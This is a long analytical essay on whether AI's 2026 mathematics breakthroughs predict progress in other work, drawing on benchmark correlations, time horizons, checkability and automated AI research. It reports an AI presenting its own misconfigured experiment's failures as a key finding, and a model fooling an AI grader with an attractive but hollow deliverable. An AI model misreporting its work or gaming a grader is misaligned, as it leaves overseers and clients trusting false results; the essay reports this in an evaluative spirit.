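A model whose capability (*C*) equals the benchmark's difficulty (*D*) should score 50%. If its capability is 10 points above the difficulty and the slope (*a*) is 0.1, it should score 73%. A computer then finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores at once. Because the benchmarks have some models in common, the index can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if nobody gave them the same test.

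A single number per model summarizes its performance across benchmarks surprisingly well. Epoch AI ranked models on each benchmark and compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) also found strong positive correlations across 39 models and 14 benchmarks. He points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean this kind of correlation between abilities, not the number of abilities a person has.

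The index includes mathematics benchmarks, so a rise in it is not separate evidence that skill in mathematics goes with skill elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from November 2025, therefore looked for patterns that a single number would miss. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on.

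The first component accounted for about half of the variation. All its listed weights were positive, so it amounts to general ability. The olympiad-style test had a weight of 0.28, close to the highest. The hardest tier of FrontierMath, the closest to research, had the lowest listed weight, 0.19. Research mathematics may be less typical of general ability than contest mathematics, but most models at the time solved so few of that tier's problems that their scores could hardly vary, which could also explain the low weight.

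The second component was only just distinguishable from noise. Four benchmarks in which a model acts as an agent, by operating a computer or running a simulated office or factory, had large positive weights. Two vision tests had negative weights, as did FrontierMath's hardest tier, at −0.26. The component therefore contrasted agentic work with mathematics, but only at the hardest tier, and contrasted it more strongly with vision. A colleague of the post's author immediately said of the component, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

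A year later a Claude model proved the Riemann hypothesis, so skill at agentic work was evidently no lasting obstacle to skill at research mathematics. Claude's mathematics may have improved along with everything else, or Anthropic may have decided to work on mathematics specifically.

### Why correlation does not prove transfer

Epoch AI calls these two possibilities the "deep" and the "contingent" world. In the deep world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves the model at all of them. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate, and models get better at all of them because customers want them all and developers work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

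A simple model shows how. Suppose a model's scores depend on its size and overall training, *E*, and on training aimed at each subject:

mathematics = E + m
law = E + l

If *E*, *m* and *l* are independent and *m* and *l* vary equally, the correlation between the two scores across models is

Var(E) / [Var(E) + Var(m)],

where Var means variance, a measure of how much something differs from model to model. If Var(E) is 9 and Var(m) is 1, the correlation is 0.9. Yet extra mathematics training for any one model raises its law score by nothing at all. In the same way, children with bigger feet read better, because older children have both bigger feet and more schooling.

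Differences in the models' ages inflate the benchmark correlations too. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, and thinks this helps to explain the high correlation between FrontierMath and METR's time horizons. Bigger models trained on more data of all kinds improve at many kinds of task. A better comparison would use only models released within the same few months, because *E* varies less among them.

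Correlation without transfer is still useful to a forecaster. In the example above, a model that scores 10 points better than expected at mathematics should on average score 9 points better than expected at law, because most of the surprise probably comes from *E*. But this depends on developers continuing to divide their effort as they did before. If they competed over famous theorems, so that Var(m) rose from 1 to 9, the expected gain in law would be only 5 points. Several companies had obvious reasons to concentrate on mathematics in 2026, so a forecaster using correlations from 2025 would probably infer too much about other work from the autumn's proofs.

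Epoch AI took the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, and thought developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence. It saw no obvious limit to how much they could add. In a contingent world, AI would keep improving across the board, but only while companies could afford each improvement.

### How fast other fields are improving

Growth rates are another test of a common cause. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied METR's time horizon measure to nine benchmarks, some in software and some in other fields. The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. With METR's typical slope, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks and about 23% of the time on four-hour ones.

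| Field | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time | Growth over two years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | Within a group at 50 to 200 minutes or more | About 3 months | 256-fold |
| METR's software and research tasks | About 100 minutes | About 4 months | 64-fold |
| Using a computer by sight | 40 to 100 times shorter than that group | Similar to that group, 2 to 6 months | 16-fold to 4,096-fold |
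| Tesla's self-driving software | Not comparable | About 20 months | 2.3-fold |

AI's performance in mathematics, science questions and programming was at a similar level and improving quickly, which is consistent with a common cause. Its computer use was improving at a similar rate but was about two years behind. If that lag were typical of desk work, a breakthrough in mathematics would be a good sign of what to expect in other desk work two years later. The lag may have come from inaccurate mouse clicks, to which the developers of one computer-use benchmark traced 75% of the failures they examined. Driving is a serious exception, because at those rates contest mathematics would improve more in four months than driving would in two years.

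These figures are rough. Nobody timed contestants on each mathematics question, so METR estimated the times from the length of the exam. METR also expects AI to do better on benchmarks than on real work, because tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on. The two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and their main skills hardly appear in any of the nine benchmarks. The comparison therefore mostly covers fields in which one would expect AI to do well.

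METR's results are also a problem for "AGI time", because Bubeck's measure is a single length. Models that could work for an hour or more at mathematics could manage only a minute or so of computer use. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model could therefore have a week of AGI time in mathematics and only minutes in another field.

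Some abilities may hardly be improving. In July, two months before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark in which models repeatedly play a complicated board game, *Earthborne Rangers*. A person would get better with practice, but Epoch AI saw little evidence that the models learned from experience. This is only one game, but an AI that can't learn on the job would struggle to replace most employees, however good it is at mathematics.

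### The hardest instances of a category

The AI alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that broad categories such as "mathematics research" mislead people, who see that AI can do some of it and conclude that AI can do, or soon will do, mathematics research in general. Most instances of a category are far from its most powerful instances. Programming, for example, includes both adjusting a website's layout and inventing a new algorithm, and a system may be excellent at the first while being far from able to do the second.

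He expects large gains on problems that can be solved by systematically working out consequences, which he calls "algebraicness", and he considers such gains weak evidence of AGI. Asked whether AI's solutions to Erdős problems had changed his mind, he answered, "Very little / hard to evaluate." He would be more impressed by an AI that originated mathematical concepts, particularly if mathematicians began taking many of them directly from a model's reasoning and building theory on them.

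The unit distance result is a borderline case. Erdős's 1946 construction can be understood using numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. The model replaced these with more elaborate number systems whose extra symmetries produce more pairs of points at distance one. The number theorist Arul Shankar said the proof shows that AI is "capable of having original ingenious ideas". But number theorists already knew these tools well, and were astonished that the tools had anything to do with geometry. Benson-Tilsen could fairly say that the model found a brilliant use for existing concepts but did not invent a new one.

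The weakness of his objection is that someone who can always divide a category again after AI succeeds at part of it will never have to change a forecast. He half admits this when he allows that "a novel math concept that mathematicians then find interesting" might turn out to be another poor category, with examples that AI can reach without much general intelligence. But he is right that success at proving theorems doesn't establish that AI can do other work. Even if AI improves at both mathematics and biology, it may have become good only at the parts of each that resemble what it could already do, and an AGI has to do the rest as well.

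The Riemann proof should be a better test of his view than the Erdős problems were, because its chain of theta lifts looks more like a new idea than a long calculation. But the approach was Alpöge's, and in early December mathematicians were still working out which of the proof's ideas were new and which they could use elsewhere.

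## Why mathematics may be easier for AI than other work

Even if the same models are good at mathematics and at other things, AI could stay much better at mathematics because theorems are easier to practise on, attempt repeatedly and check than most paid work. Some occupations share these advantages, and AI should master those sooner than the rest.

### Answers that a program can check

Checking provides a verifiable reward during training, so the model can learn from its own attempts. After training, the system can use checking to discard failed attempts, so a model that is usually wrong can still deliver a correct proof.

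The second benefit depends on an extremely accurate checker, and the rarer correct attempts are, the more accurate the checker has to be. Suppose a system makes 10,000 attempts at a problem and about ten are right. Lean's kernel will find those ten. A human reviewer who wrongly accepts 1% of bad attempts would pass the ten along with about 100 bad ones, so an accepted attempt would have only a 9% chance of being right.

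Mathematicians also have trouble checking proofs that aren't in Lean. Daniel Litt, who made the bet about AI and the *Annals*, told Epoch AI around the end of 2025 that he had counted twelve or thirteen new papers in two months about the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium problem in algebraic geometry. All but one were nonsense, apparently written by language models. He used to spot nonsense in ten seconds, but now it took him minutes. In the worst case, the introduction was reasonable and he had to read to the middle of the paper. By October 2026, AI-written proofs had given mathematicians a lot of extra work, according to *AI is shaking up the field of mathematics. But what comes next?* (Brumfiel, 2026). Only formal mathematics has a perfect checker, and much of the subject is still hard to formalise.

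Tests give programmers a good way to check their work too, though a program can pass every test and still be badly designed. Chip designers can simulate a circuit before anyone manufactures it. In cybersecurity, an attack either gets into the target computer or doesn't. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench, slightly above its 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

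### Unlimited practice

Because a program can score any answer, developers can make new exercises by altering old ones, without knowing the new answers in advance. For example, they might drop one assumption from a known theorem and have the model prove or disprove the altered statement.

This advantage varies within mathematics. Litt found that models were better than he was at proving inequalities but weak in algebraic geometry, and guessed that training data for inequalities was more plentiful and easier to generate.

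Games also offer unlimited practice with a clear result. Epoch AI reported in October that within six months the best models had gone from struggling to beat the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at its base difficulty. A lawyer, by contrast, can study only as many cases as people have brought. A manager may wait years to learn whether a decision was good, and even then can't see what the alternative would have led to.

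### A complete statement and no physical work

The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem specifies exactly what would count as a solution. Few clients can describe what they want so precisely. But a precise description can still admit solutions that don't settle the main question, and this one allows a solution that leaves the unforced problem open. A prize committee may have to accept such a solution, while a client would probably ask for the work to be redone.

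Research mathematicians also have to find good questions, so this advantage applies to only part of their job. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who heard Szegedy's prediction in 2019, thinks people may stay involved because they know what to ask, according to Fortune (2026).

Since a proof requires no physical work, adding computers speeds up the search, as it did for Navier–Stokes. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic had roughly 1,000 agents translate the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a formal one, which took 30 hours. An extra 1,000 agents would not help a biologist who is waiting for cells to grow. Failure also does much less harm in mathematics, where a bad attempt uses up some computing time, than in surgery, where it injures a patient.

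Programming, translation and accounting, like mathematics, require no physical work. Nursing, plumbing and the experimental sciences do, although AI can help plan experiments and analyze the results.

### One success among thousands of attempts

If each of *n* independent attempts has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
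|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had each worked alone, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of proving a Navier–Stokes result, it is more likely than not that at least one would have succeeded.

The agents were not independent, since they exchanged millions of messages. This could have helped, by letting one agent build on another's partial result, or hurt, by leading them all to follow the same bad idea. Copies of one model also tend to fail on the same problems. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model can solve a problem, in which case each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and a 90% chance that it cannot. The average chance of success per attempt is 1 in 1,000, as in the top row of the table, but 10,000 attempts have only a 10% chance of producing a solution, and a million attempts would do no better.

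Litt gave a reason to expect this when he said that the three or four models that were reasonably good at mathematics tended to solve the same benchmark problems, whereas at least one person had solved every problem in those benchmarks. In the September effort, OpenAI's agents attempted six Millennium problems and solved one, which is also consistent with shared blind spots. Repeated attempts help most when a problem is barely within reach.

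Mathematics has many problems of that kind because so few people work on each one. Litt said that for many problems only about ten people know what the words in the statement mean, and some of those problems may not be difficult. A system that tries every problem will find the easy ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has a language model write programs, scores their output and builds on the best ones. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how a team tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a member of the team, said that an expert could have obtained any one of the results with a few months' work. But no single expert could have done so in every area AlphaEvolve covered.

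### What an answer is worth

If each independent attempt at a problem has probability *p* of succeeding, it takes 1/*p* attempts on average to get one success. At $100 an attempt and a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a solution would cost about $1 million on average. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes, which made sense because a solution to a Millennium problem is permanent, anyone can use it, and it brings a company a lot of publicity.

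Very little other work could justify such spending. In November, SemiAnalysis, which studies the AI industry, released GDPx, a benchmark of professional work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks aren't worth even the price of using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The stakes are also high in some other fields, such as drug discovery and chip design, but a new drug needs clinical trials however much computing went into designing it.

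### Work in which every step must succeed

In November, Kai Williams contrasted solving the hardest problems in mathematics with planning a wedding. Wedding planning lacks nearly all the advantages above. The couple may not know what they want until they have seen some options, no program can check whether the plan is good, and they will hold the wedding only once.

Small chances of error add up over such a plan. Suppose a wedding involves 40 arrangements, such as booking the caterer and telling them about a guest's nut allergy. A planner who has a 95% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, has only a 13% chance of getting all 40 right. To have a 90% chance, the planner needs about a 99.7% chance of getting each one right. Good planners do better than this calculation suggests because they confirm bookings and fix mistakes, but they discover some mistakes only on the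 wedding day.

A long proof has thousands of steps that must all be correct, but a system working in Lean can check each step and try again if it fails. Suppose it gets a step right only half the time but can make up to 20 independent attempts at each. It will then fail at any given step about once in a million times, and it will complete a 1,000-step proof 99.9% of the time. Real proofs are harder because the system also has to find out what the steps are, and a false step will fail however often the system tries it. Still, quick, exact checking can make an unreliable system reliable. Work such as planning a wedding has no comparable check, so repeated attempts don't help in the same way.

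### Moravec's paradox

Mathematics may also be easier for AI than it looks because people are poor judges of difficulty. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests but could not see or move around as well as a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing, moving and reacting to each other for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly left fewer descendants, while abstract reasoning is far more recent. People are therefore extremely good at catching a ball, which feels effortless, and rather bad at algebra, which feels hard, so a machine has a lower standard to match in algebra.

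On this view, the Riemann hypothesis has remained unsolved for so long partly because human brains are poorly suited to the task. The last skills to expect from AI are those that nearly everyone has, such as handling unfamiliar objects and sensing that a guest is upset.

Some recent evidence is consistent with this. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale built from real freelance projects, records how long professionals took on each one. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the models' success rate did not fall on longer projects and may have risen slightly. Models could finish in minutes some programming and digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music and playtesting a live video game, which a skilled professional does quickly. These results count against using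 the time a task takes people to measure its difficulty for AI, although METR's time horizons fit programming tasks well.

Moravec's paradox is less useful for forecasting. It gives no dates, and it doesn't fit every case, since current models are good at conversation, which children learn without lessons. Anson Ho, who interviewed Litt with a colleague at Epoch AI, said he would usually explain AI's uneven abilities by something like Moravec's paradox, but that the same unevenness appears within mathematics. Evolution did not prepare anyone for inequalities or algebraic geometry, so the paradox can't explain why models were so much better at one than the other. Differences in training data and ease of checking explain the gap better.

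### Litt's case that the unevenness could last

Litt replied to Ho that research mathematics involves more than one ability. Mathematicians differ in how they think, and he doubted that anyone else could prove quite the same theorems as he does. He suggested treating a model as one more mathematician, very good at some problems and bad at others. Even a brilliant one would leave work for everybody else, as the Fields Medallist Maxim Kontsevich does. AI could therefore surpass people in many areas of mathematics but lag behind in others for a long time.

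Litt thought people were much better than AI at getting to know new mathematical objects. Mathematicians play with a new kind of object, work out examples and gradually develop an intuition for it, which Litt called making friends with it. His example was Gestalten, a new kind of space that Peter Scholze, another Fields Medallist, was developing. He said a model could look up the paper but could not work with the idea, and that the only way to teach it properly was to train a new model, at enormous cost. If he is right, AI will be weakest at working with the newest theories.

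In the same interview, Litt said he expected AI working on its own to solve no Millennium problems in the next ten years. He gave about a 15% chance that anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis in that time, and said progress in AI had hardly changed that estimate. By February 2026 he expected to lose his bet. In September, OpenAI's proof for Navier–Stokes seems to have refuted his prediction about the Millennium problems, less than a year after he made it. The most famous result of all then came in number theory, which he had named with algebraic geometry as a field where models were "just not that good".

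The weaknesses he pointed to lasted less than a year, so a current weakness is poor evidence of a permanent one. His more general claim has held up better. GPT-6 Astra, which nearly completed FrontierMath's hardest tier, solved only two of the 68 Erdős problems Adamczewski and Bloom gave it.

Litt, however, didn't believe mathematics was a special case. He thought the main obstacle to automating good research, as with any other work, was that models couldn't do tasks that take a person six months. Once they could do software projects of that length, he would not be surprised to see them do high-quality mathematics as well. But models still fail at many jobs that take a professional a few hours, so length can't be the only obstacle.

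### Results on ordinary work

GPT-6 Astra has results on several kinds of work, so they can be compared within a single model. The mathematics and computer-use scores come from OpenAI, and the office score comes from Epoch AI. Hinchcliffe relays the other two from Anthropic's comparisons.

| Work | Benchmark | What the score counts | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-level mathematics with known answers | FrontierMath, hardest tier | Correct answers | 98% |
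| Operating a computer | OSWorld 2.0 | Computer-use performance | 72.6% |
| Tasks at a research organisation | Epoch Automation Reports | Requirements met | 65% |
| Handling objects with two simulated robot arms | RoboDojo Sim | Benchmark score | 29.8% |
| Freelance projects | Remote Labor Index | Projects as good as a professional's | 20.8% |

The benchmarks differ in difficulty and count different things, so the gap between 98% and 20.8% has no exact meaning. The order of the scores is still roughly what one would expect if exact statements and automatic checking help AI. But these can't be the whole explanation. Programs can check software too, yet Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record in mathematics while trailing an older Claude model in software.

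The 65% score overstates how much of the office work the model could take over. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that its own staff do and marked the results by the standards it applies to employees. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that 65% is still a failure, because an employer would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

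The models did better on well-defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style, but its chart was too cluttered to read easily, while a human designer made a clean one. Astra's mistake is more worrying, because a person can see at once that a chart is bad but might believe a false finding. In Lean, a mistake of that kind would not have compiled.

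Epoch AI repeated the study in November with newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on its general index of capabilities. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for an employee. A research organisation is a small and unusual workplace, but its tasks are probably closer to AI's strengths than those of most employers.

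The latest result on the Remote Labor Index is much better than Astra's. The projects include architecture, animation, audio and web design, and human evaluators compare each piece of work with what a paid professional delivered. In November, Fable 5.2 did at least as well as the professional on 41.3% of projects, about twice the share of any competitor in Anthropic's comparison, but fell short on the rest.

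People who use these models for many kinds of desk work report something similar. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, had early access to Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he calls it "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. He says it still does much worse than people at important parts of many tasks, but the gaps are harder to describe now that they no longer come from simple errors or invented facts. His definition excludes physical work, dealing with other people and, as he notes, most actual jobs.

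Benchmarks of professional work also have gaps. OpenAI chose the fields in GDPval by their share of the economy, which Kan and colleagues think is a mistake because AI's effects are so unevenly spread. Their own benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including law, biology and chip design. They deliberately left out government and real estate. That selection is sensible for somebody deciding which model to buy, but much less useful for judging how close AI is to doing every job, since the omitted fields may be the ones in which AI is furthest behind.

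Physical work is the hardest to assess. Fable 5.2, a general language model, scored 64.9% on the simulated robot tasks, more than double Astra's result. This suggests that some of what such models learn carries over to controlling a body. But a simulator gives a robot the same advantages that Lean gives a mathematician, since attempts take little effort, nothing breaks and a program can score the outcome. Real kitchens and building sites have slippery floors and worn screws, and a restaurant wouldn't keep using a robot that drops one plate in 20.

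### Making other work easier to check

People can give other kinds of work some of the features that favour mathematics. They can write tests for software and build simulators for robots, and a company can turn a vague task into a list of requirements, as Epoch AI did. Office work probably had few such tests or lists some years ago. Developers have a large incentive to create them, because they can train models on tasks that can be scored reliably.

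Approximate checkers can be fooled. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on four older models matched that of human evaluators. On a newer model, GPT-5.5, the judge passed 17.9% of projects and people passed 6.25%, so people would have rejected at least 65% of the work that the judge accepted. For one project, a 3D bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. To notice this, a judge has to open the design software and inspect the 3D model, which current AI does poorly. An AI trained against such a judge might learn to make more attractive pictures without improving the designs.

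An imperfect checker is still useful. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did. The Center also improved the results by having a second agent criticise each piece of work as a demanding client would. The first agent then revised the work until the critic accepted it or the money ran out. The critic provided a weaker form of the feedback that Lean gives on a proof.

Models are also improving at work that only people can score reliably. The best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index when it came out, about a year before Fable 5.2. The score has since risen to 41.3%, partly because of better tools and the critic, though a client would care only about the result. At Epoch AI, Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task from their study because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, and the staff now partly automate it. These gains are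 hard to reconcile with the view that AI improves only where a machine can mark the answers.

### Telling a lasting gap from a short delay

The Remote Labor Index offers one test of whether the gap between mathematics and other work will last. The score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in roughly a year, a 27-fold increase in the odds of success. If the odds rise 27-fold again by late 2027, the score will reach about 95%, and freelance work on a computer will have followed mathematics after a short delay. If the score levels off at, say, 60%, and the remaining failures are mostly projects that no program can check, the gap will look much more durable.

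A high score could still come from training on similar projects, so it would help to test models in occupations that developers have ignored. Steady improvement there would suggest that models are gaining general ability. If models improved only in fields for which companies had bought training data, AI might take many years to learn the remaining jobs.

Reliability needs a separate test, because a company can choose the best of 1,000 proofs but usually gets only one chance with a customer. Researchers could compare a model's success rate on the first attempt with how often it succeeds at least once in 100 attempts. If the first rate rises to match the second, AI will depend less on the repeated attempts that mathematics allows.

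For physical work, the most informative test would compare how well robots do tasks in simulation with how well they do the same tasks in real, unfamiliar rooms. If a robot did nearly as well in a stranger's kitchen as in the simulator, one of the best reasons for expecting a long delay before HLMI would no longer hold. That reason would still hold if AI succeeded only at desk work, however quickly it did so.

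## From mathematics to automated AI research

A gap between mathematics and other work would matter much less if AI could close it by improving itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Olle Häggström think it soon could. On their view, a system that proves great theorems doesn't need to know how to plan a wedding, because it is close to mastering the one job that leads to all the others, which is making better AI. The argument runs:

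1. AI can become very good at any task that has a reliable test of success.
2. Improving AI is such a task.
3. AI will therefore soon be very good at improving AI.
4. Those improvements will then supply the abilities that AGI still lacks.

In the statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky compares the Riemann proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% enriched, so the stock isn't deadly yet, but he fears that "the process line may generalize". The comparison assumes the disputed point that the training behind a proof will also produce a good AI researcher. Nobody knows this to be true, whereas engineers know that the process that enriches uranium to 15% can continue to 90%.

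Häggström relies instead on the resemblance between the skills. He expects AI to transform his own profession, but calls this "small potatoes" next to what the mathematics suggests about AI research. If practice at mathematics taught a model nothing useful about AI research, his argument would be much weaker, though he could still point to AI's progress in software engineering. Yudkowsky's argument would be only slightly weaker, because a company could apply the same training methods directly to AI research. The patchy transfer in the experiments on small models is therefore a bigger problem for Häggström than for Yudkowsky.

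### Which parts of AI research resemble mathematics

| Part of AI research | Example | What the mathematics results show about it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical ideas | Proving that a new training method needs fewer steps | A lot, since this is mathematics |
| Code | Writing fast software for thousands of chips | Something, since a Lean proof is a kind of program |
| Running experiments | Noticing that a training run has gone wrong | Little |
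| Choosing what to try | Deciding which of 50 ideas deserves a month of computing | Little, since people chose the famous problems |
| Computing power | Building data centres | Nothing |

A lack of mathematical ideas is probably not the main constraint on AI research. Developers often discover that a change works well before anyone can explain why, so a machine that could prove any theorem about neural networks would still need experiments to find out which changes help.

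AI may find much better training algorithms the way it has found proofs. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of such discoveries could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. Pachocki knows more than outsiders about what OpenAI's systems can do, but he says only that this could happen, without giving a probability.

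### Whether "better AI" has a good test

The best candidate for an automatic test is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and the overall loss is the average over many tokens. A model that gave every correct token a 25% chance would have a loss of 1.39, and at 50% the loss would be 0.69. Some developers instead report perplexity, which is *e* to the power of the loss, or 4 and 2 in these examples. Nobody has to judge the output, and a model can't lower its loss by writing something that merely sounds good.

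Loss is still an incomplete measure of a model's capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

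Testing a training method is also far more expensive than checking a proof. Lean's kernel checks a proof in minutes, but researchers have to train a model to find out whether a new method works. They save money by training small models first, but the results can mislead them. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A design might make training only 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ calculations but four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. An AI that tested ideas only at the smaller scale would probably discard this design.

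So the second step of the argument holds for many parts of AI research, but the tests are slower and less complete than a proof checker. People also have to decide what a better AI should be better at. METR recently asked AI models to do that kind of work by designing new evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

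### What AI can already do in AI research

The most direct evidence comes from inside the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied greatly by type of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models.

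That 25% counts against the claim that AI masters whatever has a good test. Serving code is fairly easy to test, because its output should match that of the existing code and its speed can be measured. Monitoring a training run seems to need more judgement, yet the agents did it much better. The selected Erdős problems also count against the claim, since Lean could have checked a solution to any of them. A good test makes rapid improvement more likely, but it isn't enough on its own to make a task achievable for AI. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can easily verify answers.

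OpenAI's figures also depend on which tasks staff choose to delegate. The 46% figure overstates how much of the research AI could do if staff mainly delegate tasks they expect an agent to manage. If they have been delegating harder tasks as the agents improve, the rise from 23% understates the progress. The work is also expensive. OpenAI says the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the bills of top researchers at $23,000 a day.

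METR's results look much better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the doubling rate holds, AI would complete half of such tasks that take a working month (about 170 hours) by about September 2027.

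The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. An agent that completes 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours has a time horizon of roughly three hours or a little less, about a ninth of METR's 27. If the horizon was three hours in October 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a month in about July 2028, ten months later than METR's figure implies. Naam thinks even that rate is too fast for real research, because OpenAI's internal horizon, measured at 80% success, grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implied. OpenAI's figures deserve more weight here because its tasks are closer to the work that has to be automated, although METR's test was more controlled.

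It is less clear how well AI can choose what to try, a skill people in the field call research taste. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, says that reinforcement learning is hard to apply to choosing a new research direction. But in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, though the tasks had verifiable answers.

### Whether AI research has sped up

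If AI were already improving AI, progress should be faster than before. METR examined this at Anthropic for 11 weeks, with access to internal data and staff. Its report caused many of the November revisions to AGI timelines, and *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the main figures. Before October 2025, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since then they have gained about 29 a year, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the benchmark questions were, the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

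METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would be multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. METR stressed that this was a guess, and outsiders can't easily check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

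The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gives another explanation, which doesn't involve AI doing research, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI agents, which weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same factor about a year later, perhaps simply because it got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning later. That would be a one-time speedup, with no reason to expect another.

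METR's view is compatible with part of this, since METR thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began. METR attributes the faster pace in late 2026 mainly to AI, but Anthropic redacted the reasons. A further acceleration at Anthropic that no new training method explains would be good evidence for METR's reading over nostalgebraist's.

Pretraining loss at OpenAI appears to show an even bigger acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses 13 of the company's models, tested on unseen code from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At those rates, it fell by 0.117 in nine months of 2026, more than in the previous four years combined. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a model and its training,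 would have suggested a slowdown.

This acceleration also has a more ordinary explanation. The commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem in about March 2026 with a model code-named Spud, so two years of human research produced its gains all at once. The date fits well with the sharp bend in the loss curve in February. If gw is right, the curve will flatten again when OpenAI has used up the backlog.

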